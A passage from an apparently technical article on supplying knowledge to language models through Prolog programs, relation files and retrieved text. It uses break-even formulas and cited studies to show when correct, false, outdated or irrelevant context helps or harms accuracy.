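Even when Prolog returned an answer, the final answer exactly matched the correct one in only 47% of cases on HotpotQA, 60% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 23% on MuSiQue, though this measure also rejects correct answers that are worded differently. If the model extracts a false fact, the error affects every later step.

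The notes and passages were most useful on HotpotQA, where Prolog's exact matching of names often caused problems. When the model was given only Prolog's answer, its F1 fell from 59.1 to 49.6 on HotpotQA, but by less than 2 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. With the notes and passages, the model could recognise matches that Prolog had missed.

In another test, the prompt contained all the relevant documents, so the model no longer had to search. On the Wikipedia questions, π-CoT and ordinary step-by-step reasoning did about equally well. On PhantomWiki, whose questions are about invented people and their relationships, π-CoT raised F1 from 71.9 to 91.4 with a small set of documents and from 41.7 to 56.9 with a set ten times as large. Its advantage was larger on the harder questions, where the model had to follow several branches at once.

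### Choosing between running and reading

Let *t* be the chance that the translation is right, and *r* the chance that the model handles one step of a proof correctly when it reads. If the steps are independent, running a proof of *n* steps is more accurate when

*t* > *r*^*n*.

With *t* = 95% and *r* = 99.9%, reading is better for proofs of up to about 51 steps. If *r* is 99%, running is better from six steps on. These numbers are assumptions, but they show why the answer depends on the length of the proof and changes as models improve.

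Running the program also makes more sense when the rules rarely change. If a model translates a 50-clause contract again for every question, and gets each clause right 99% of the time, the whole translation is correct about 61% of the time. A company that uses the same contract for years can have a lawyer check the Prolog version once. After that, the model only has to supply the facts of each case, such as dates and amounts. The rules should also be easy to translate, with defined terms and explicit exceptions.

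Before relying on the program, the company can write test cases with known answers and run them whenever the rules change. The test tool of Mensfelt and colleagues supports this. For the club, one case would be a member who is too young to vote. The faulty rule would give that member a vote, so the test would fail even though the program runs without errors.

Letting the model read the program is usually better when the categories are vague or the decision depends on wording. To recognise an accent fallacy, someone has to judge whether a change of stress alters the meaning of a sentence. Prolog can combine the answers to the four yes/no questions about this fallacy, but the model has to supply those answers. If it gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all four right only 81% of the time, and a strict rule would reject about one genuine accent fallacy in five. A model that reads the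 same questions can still choose the fallacy when three answers fit well and the fourth is doubtful.

A file of confusion relations doesn't need an interpreter either, because an ordinary program can look up the relevant pairs before the model sees the text, as in the Flipkart experiment.

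## When does supplied knowledge mislead the model or add nothing?

A file of relations lowers accuracy when it causes more errors than it corrects. A model that does well without the file has more right answers that the file could turn into wrong ones, so a file that helped an older model can harm a newer, more accurate one. In tests from 2026, models often followed false information on questions they could answer correctly without it, usually without mentioning the contradiction. Irrelevant information hardly affected some models but seriously harmed the performance of others.

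### The break-even point

Suppose that a model answers correctly with probability *p*. Supplied knowledge corrects a share *f* of its errors and spoils a share *b* of its right answers. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*,

so the knowledge helps only if

*f*/*b* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

The table gives the break-even ratio at four levels of accuracy. The last column shows the effect of knowledge that corrects 30% of wrong answers and turns 10% of right answers into wrong ones. These figures are calculated, not experimental results.

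| Accuracy without the knowledge | Break-even *f*/*b* | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.8 | +12.4 points |
| 75% | 3 | none |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 points |
| 98% | 49 | −9.2 points |

The fallacy models scored about 44% with descriptions alone. At that accuracy, added knowledge can still help even if the share of right answers it spoils is slightly larger than the share of wrong answers it corrects. When a model already scores 90%, the share corrected must be more than nine times the share spoiled.

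*f* and *b* also depend on the model. A bad line may mislead a stronger model less often, but the stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to correct. Both shares can be measured by running the model on the same labelled texts with and without the file, then counting the answers that change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. A model with 90% accuracy makes only about 20 errors on 200 texts, so a reliable estimate of *f* takes many more texts.

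### Random knowledge as a control

Knowledge can also appear to help when its content makes no difference. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined five systems that added facts from a knowledge graph to BERT or RoBERTa, small language models of the late 2010s. Normally, a program finds the things a text mentions and gives the model facts about them, both during training for a task and in the test. The researchers replaced these facts with randomly chosen ones, and in some runs with random numbers.

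Across 12 datasets, matched facts did no better overall than random ones. In classifying the things named in a text, for example, ERNIE had an F1 of 75.3 with matched facts, 75.4 with random facts and 75.1 with random numbers. BERT without any additions scored 73.6. The researchers suggest that the models treated the facts as noise, and that a little noise during training made them more robust.

They then tried a smaller, cleaner set of facts that gave only a thing's name, type and general concept, such as (Grumpy Cat, cat, animal). On FewRel, a dataset for identifying relations between things, the F1 was now 87.3 with matched facts and 83.4 with random ones. In a small test with ChatGPT, accuracy was 88% without added facts, 88% with the ordinary ones and 92% with the cleaner ones.

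The main result concerns models trained with the added facts. A model that is shown random facts throughout training can learn to ignore them, but a model given a file in its prompt has had no such training. The result therefore doesn't show that relations in prompts are useless.

Prompting experiments still need the control with random relations, because adding relations to a prompt also makes it longer and often comes with an instruction to reconsider the answer. Suppose accuracy is 60% without relations, 66% with random ones and 70% with the real ones. Six of the ten points gained then don't depend on what the relations state.

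Testing a model with random relations can't replace testing it with none, because random facts may make its answers worse. In the KAPING experiment, GPT-3 scored 9 points higher with relevant triples than with random ones, but only 2 points higher than with no triples.

All conditions also need the same instructions. Canedo first compared prompts with a graph to prompts without one, but the two sets also had different instructions. The graph seemed to hurt on questions that needed three or four facts. When both sets had the same instruction, the graph helped on questions that needed up to three facts, and the result for four was inconclusive. Canedo retracted the earlier finding.

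### Dictionary definitions that lowered accuracy

A team of students at a 2023 summer school on semantic web research tested whether linguistic annotations help a model complete stories (*Semantic Web and Creative AI*, De Giorgis, Tietz and colleagues, 2025). The model read four sentences and chose the more sensible of two endings, so guessing would score 50%.

One program labelled the names in each story, for example marking Sam as a person. Another looked up other words in the dictionary WordNet and chose for each the definition that shared the most words with the definitions of the surrounding words. The prompt included the results as short triples.

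This method of choosing definitions often fails. In one story, Sam loved an old belt but gained too much weight to wear it. The triples defined "loved" in its sexual sense and "belt" as fastening something with a belt.

The team reports results with triples only for Flan-Alpaca-Base, a very small model with 220 million parameters. Adding triples lowered its accuracy on 1,571 stories from 78% to 67%. When the prompt included a worked example, the model scored 76% without triples, 70% with triples for the example only, and 58% with triples for both the example and the story.

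An 11-point drop on this many stories is about seven standard errors, so chance can't explain it. By the break-even formula, the triples must have turned at least 14% of the right answers into wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some errors.

De Giorgis and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, and suggest that factual or common-sense knowledge might work better than linguistic labels. But the prompts contained both wrong definitions and true but useless statements, such as that Sam is a person. A run with the correct definitions would have shown which of the two caused the drop. The team didn't report testing the triples on GPT-3.5, which scored 96.7% without them and had little room to improve.

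### False relations

A false relation might indicate that models often mistake contextomy for the slippery slope, when they actually mistake it for the accent fallacy. The model then compares the wrong pair of fallacies. Whether this changes its answer depends on how readily the relation overrides the model's existing knowledge.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested this with questions about Wikidata, changing only the triples in the prompt. In one version, they replaced the triples that led to the answer with copies that led to a wrong one. On questions that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could answer without any triples, it was right only 8.2% of the time with the false triples. Llama 3.1 8B was right 12.0% of the time, but it gave a wrong answer in only about 20% of cases and no answer in the rest.

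Documents that support a wrong answer similarly mislead newer and larger models. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models. They selected 86 multiple-choice questions about psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote a document supporting a wrong answer to each question. With that document in the prompt, the five models chose its answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answer more often than the others.

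About a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Those that did were much more likely to keep the right answer, though this doesn't prove that mentioning a conflict prevents the error. With Gemini and the open-weight models, the conflict often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

In a second experiment with more realistic tasks, the models pointed out nearly all the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. This is a problem for files of confusion relations, because almost any pair of similar categories sounds plausible.

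Not every task calls for resistance. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn true and false triples into text, where the right behaviour is to report the triple as it stands. The models were almost as faithful to the false ones, which scored only 0.05 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5. (With a different model as judge, the gap was three to four times as large.)

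A researcher can test how far a model follows a file by replacing the second category in some of the file's lines with a wrong one and rerunning the texts that those lines concern. If many right answers change, someone needs to check the real file line by line.

### Relations that are out of date

A relation can also become false after it is written. Confusion relations are especially likely to become outdated, because they describe a particular model's errors. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines the same problem in documents, where outdated text overrides a model's correct answer.

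Dating the information is one possible remedy. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), the prompt gives the date of each document and asks for the latest value that still holds. In Prolog, a relation that names the model could also give the year, as in `often_mistaken_for(contextomy, accent, gpt_4o, 2025)`. A program could then leave out the lines about older models.

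A date only shows which lines may need checking. Running the current model without the file on labelled texts from the two categories and counting its errors shows whether it still confuses the two.

### How many false relations are too many?

Even a few false facts can cancel the benefit of a mostly correct file if the model is already strong. In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, Havaldar and Santus (2026) provide figures that can be used to calculate this effect. They asked multiple-choice questions about 2,135 listed companies, first without any text and then with the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article.

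Each false paragraph was a description of another company with the name changed, so the model might read that Apple is a pharmaceutical company based in New Brunswick, New Jersey. Each irrelevant paragraph also described another company but kept that company's name. The table shows how often each kind of paragraph spoiled a previously right answer. The ranges cover groups of stock market indices on which the model had done better or worse without any text.

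| Model | Founding year, false | Founding year, irrelevant | Industry, false | Industry, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59–68% | 0–2% | 53–67% | 0–4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76–87% | 64–80% | 86–95% | 14–35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61–93% | 33–79% | 63–91% | 14–40% |

The models had to choose one of four answers and could not object to the paragraph, which may have raised the rates. (Another passage of the paper describes the false paragraphs differently, as the company's own text with one fact changed.)

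GPT-5 knew about 97% of the founding years without help. Assume that a true paragraph corrects every remaining error, and that a false one spoils 60% of the right answers and corrects none. If a share *s* of the paragraphs is false, they do more harm than good when

0.97 × 0.6 × *s* > 0.03 × (1 − *s*),

which is true once *s* exceeds about 5%. For a model that knows only 60% of the years and is equally easy to mislead, the limit is about 53%.

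Automatically extracted relations can closely match their sources. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes a check of 6,014 triples that a language model had extracted from documents. About 0.9% had no basis in the source or distorted its meaning, and another 1.5% were only loosely supported. But the check compared the triples only with their sources, so a triple that accurately repeated a false claim would have passed.

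Weaker extraction models make more mistakes, but *Don't Worry About Quality* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar kinds of error in models of different strength. Some relations were too general, some had the wrong meaning or direction, and others were attached to the wrong thing. The models also missed links and left out conditions such as times and places. A reversed relation is hard to spot by eye, since `often_mistaken_for(accent, contextomy)` looks as reasonable as `often_mistaken_for(contextomy, accent)`. Counting how often the model mistakes each one for the other shows which version is right.

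### When should the model trust the file?

A fixed instruction such as "always follow the file" works well only if the file is usually right. Pham Van and Tran express this as an equation. They give 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. If a share π of the supplied contexts is right, the average score of a fixed rule is

*S*(π) = π*S*(1) + (1 − π)*S*(0),

where *S*(1) is its score when the context is right and *S*(0) its score when the context is wrong. On their benchmark, methods that followed the context with Qwen scored between 64 and 72 (on a scale where 100 is perfect) with right triples, and between −57 and −74 with false ones. Taking 68 and −65 as typical values, such a method would score about 55 if 90% of the contexts were right, but −25 if only 30% were. Qwen without any context scored about −1, so following the triples was better if at least about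 half of the contexts were right.

How strongly the model and the context disagree doesn't show which is right. AdaCAD, a method that gives the context more weight when the two disagree more, was the best method for Llama when the triples were true. When the triples were false, it gave a wrong answer to 70% of the questions that Llama could answer alone, compared with 20% for ordinary prompting.

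Pham Van and Tran's own system first has the model note what it knows, as triples that confirm, contradict or add to the supplied ones. It does this six times, because a model's answers tend to vary more when it is guessing. A small trained network estimates how reliable each note is, and the user states what share of the contexts is likely to be right. On questions that the model could answer alone, accuracy with false triples rose from 8.2% to 67.0% for Qwen and from 12.0% to 32.2% for Llama. The gains disappeared on questions where the model lacked the knowledge. They also come from the whole system, so a prompt that only asks for such notes might achieve less.

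A user can estimate the share of correct relations by checking a random sample of the file. The checking should focus on lines where the file conflicts with the model's answer, because those are the only lines where the user has to choose which to trust.

Relations can also be checked before the model sees the file. In *Less is More* (2025), a language model scores the reliability of each triple, and a program removes those below a threshold. This could catch absurd relations, but it could also remove the most useful ones. For example, a scoring model that relied on general knowledge would probably reject the TREC rule that companies count as human beings.

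*KG-Guard* (2026) instead trains a small network to flag answers that the supplied graph doesn't support, with F1 scores of 82 to 87 on three collections. Such a checker can reveal that a model ignored or misread the graph, but it would miss an answer copied from a false triple, because that answer matches the graph.

### True but irrelevant relations

The accent fallacy may be hard to tell from contextomy, but knowing this doesn't help with a text when neither fallacy is a candidate. Irrelevant facts like this did almost no harm in Canedo's test as long as the prompt also contained the necessary triples. When the whole graph belonged to another question, the average score was 0.231, compared with 0.299 without a graph and 0.627 with the right one. Two of the six models did no worse with the unrelated graph than with none.

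Havaldar and Santus's results show that models can differ greatly in how well they ignore irrelevant text. GPT-5 almost always disregarded a paragraph that named another company, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and lost most of its right answers about founding years. However, one of the wrong options in each question was a fact about the company in the paragraph, so the irrelevant text could still lead a model to that option.

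Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, also found that distracting text does more harm when it resembles the task. They added distracting text to 11 tests of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, and to 48.0 with text written to resemble the task without helping to solve it. The losses were concentrated in certain tests. The score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one set of questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

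Changing the prompt to counter the distraction had little effect on Qwen3-4B, whose average score with the misleading texts went from 24.6 to 25.0. The change raised the score of another small model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, from 6.3 to 14.4 with the misleading texts but lowered it from 23.0 to 16.7 with random chat histories. Training that rewarded the models for identifying the useful information worked better, and raised Qwen's average with the misleading texts to 33.4.

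Most users can't retrain a model, but they can remove irrelevant lines from its input. They can test whether this is worth the effort by adding correct relations about categories outside the candidate set and comparing the results with and without them. The test is stricter if those categories are similar to the candidates rather than chosen at random.

### Missing relations that the model takes as denials

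Suppose a file links contextomy to the accent fallacy but not to the straw man, which misrepresents an opponent's position. A model that assumes unlisted pairs need no comparison may then fail to compare contextomy with the straw man.

Gaps in the supplied knowledge can do more harm when the prompt restricts the model to that knowledge. Canedo asked models questions without supplying any facts. They scored 0.299 when the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge, but 0.035 when it restricted them to the provided facts. The two prompts also required different answer formats, but a second version of the restrictive prompt gave a similarly low score of 0.019.

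An easy way to detect whether the model treats missing pairs as safe is to delete some correct relations and rerun the texts they concern. Accuracy should fall roughly to its level without the file. If it falls further, the model is probably making this mistake. Telling the model that the list is incomplete, and that unlisted categories may also be confused, could solve the problem, and repeating the test will show whether it does.

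### Categories that really overlap

A cookbook about sourdough belongs under both *Bread* and *Baking*. If a shop's file lists these categories as often confused, the model may switch from one defensible answer to the other. Its measured accuracy can then rise or fall without the model getting any better or worse at classifying books.

The shop can identify overlaps by giving two people the definitions and a sample of the disputed texts, and letting them assign both categories where both fit. If they often assign both, the shop can merge the categories, allow two labels, or adopt a convention and record it in the file as a distinguishing rule, for example that books only about bread go under *Bread*.

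### A formal appearance that invites trust

A line such as `often_mistaken_for(contextomy, slippery_slope).` looks the same whether it summarises 500 tested examples or one person's guess. The notation doesn't show uncertainty unless the author adds a marker for it, so a reader could easily take the precise form as a sign of careful checking.

It is unclear whether models make this mistake, because there seems to be no test of it with Prolog or triples. But Luo and colleagues varied the style of their false documents, from social media posts to scientific articles. Most models carried out the requested task in nearly all cases, whatever the style. Claude Sonnet 5 did so less often when the document was more formal, the opposite of what greater trust would produce. The formal documents also contained more detail, so style was not the only difference. With formal documents, however, the models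 were less clear about which claims came from the document and which from their own knowledge.

A direct test would give the model the same false relations as Prolog facts, as plain sentences and as sentences marked as unverified. If the model follows the Prolog facts more often than the plain sentences, the notation itself makes it more likely to accept false relations. If the model follows the relations less often only when they are marked as unverified, the file should record where each relation came from, for instance by including the number of errors it is based on, as in `often_mistaken_for(contextomy, accent, errors(14))`.
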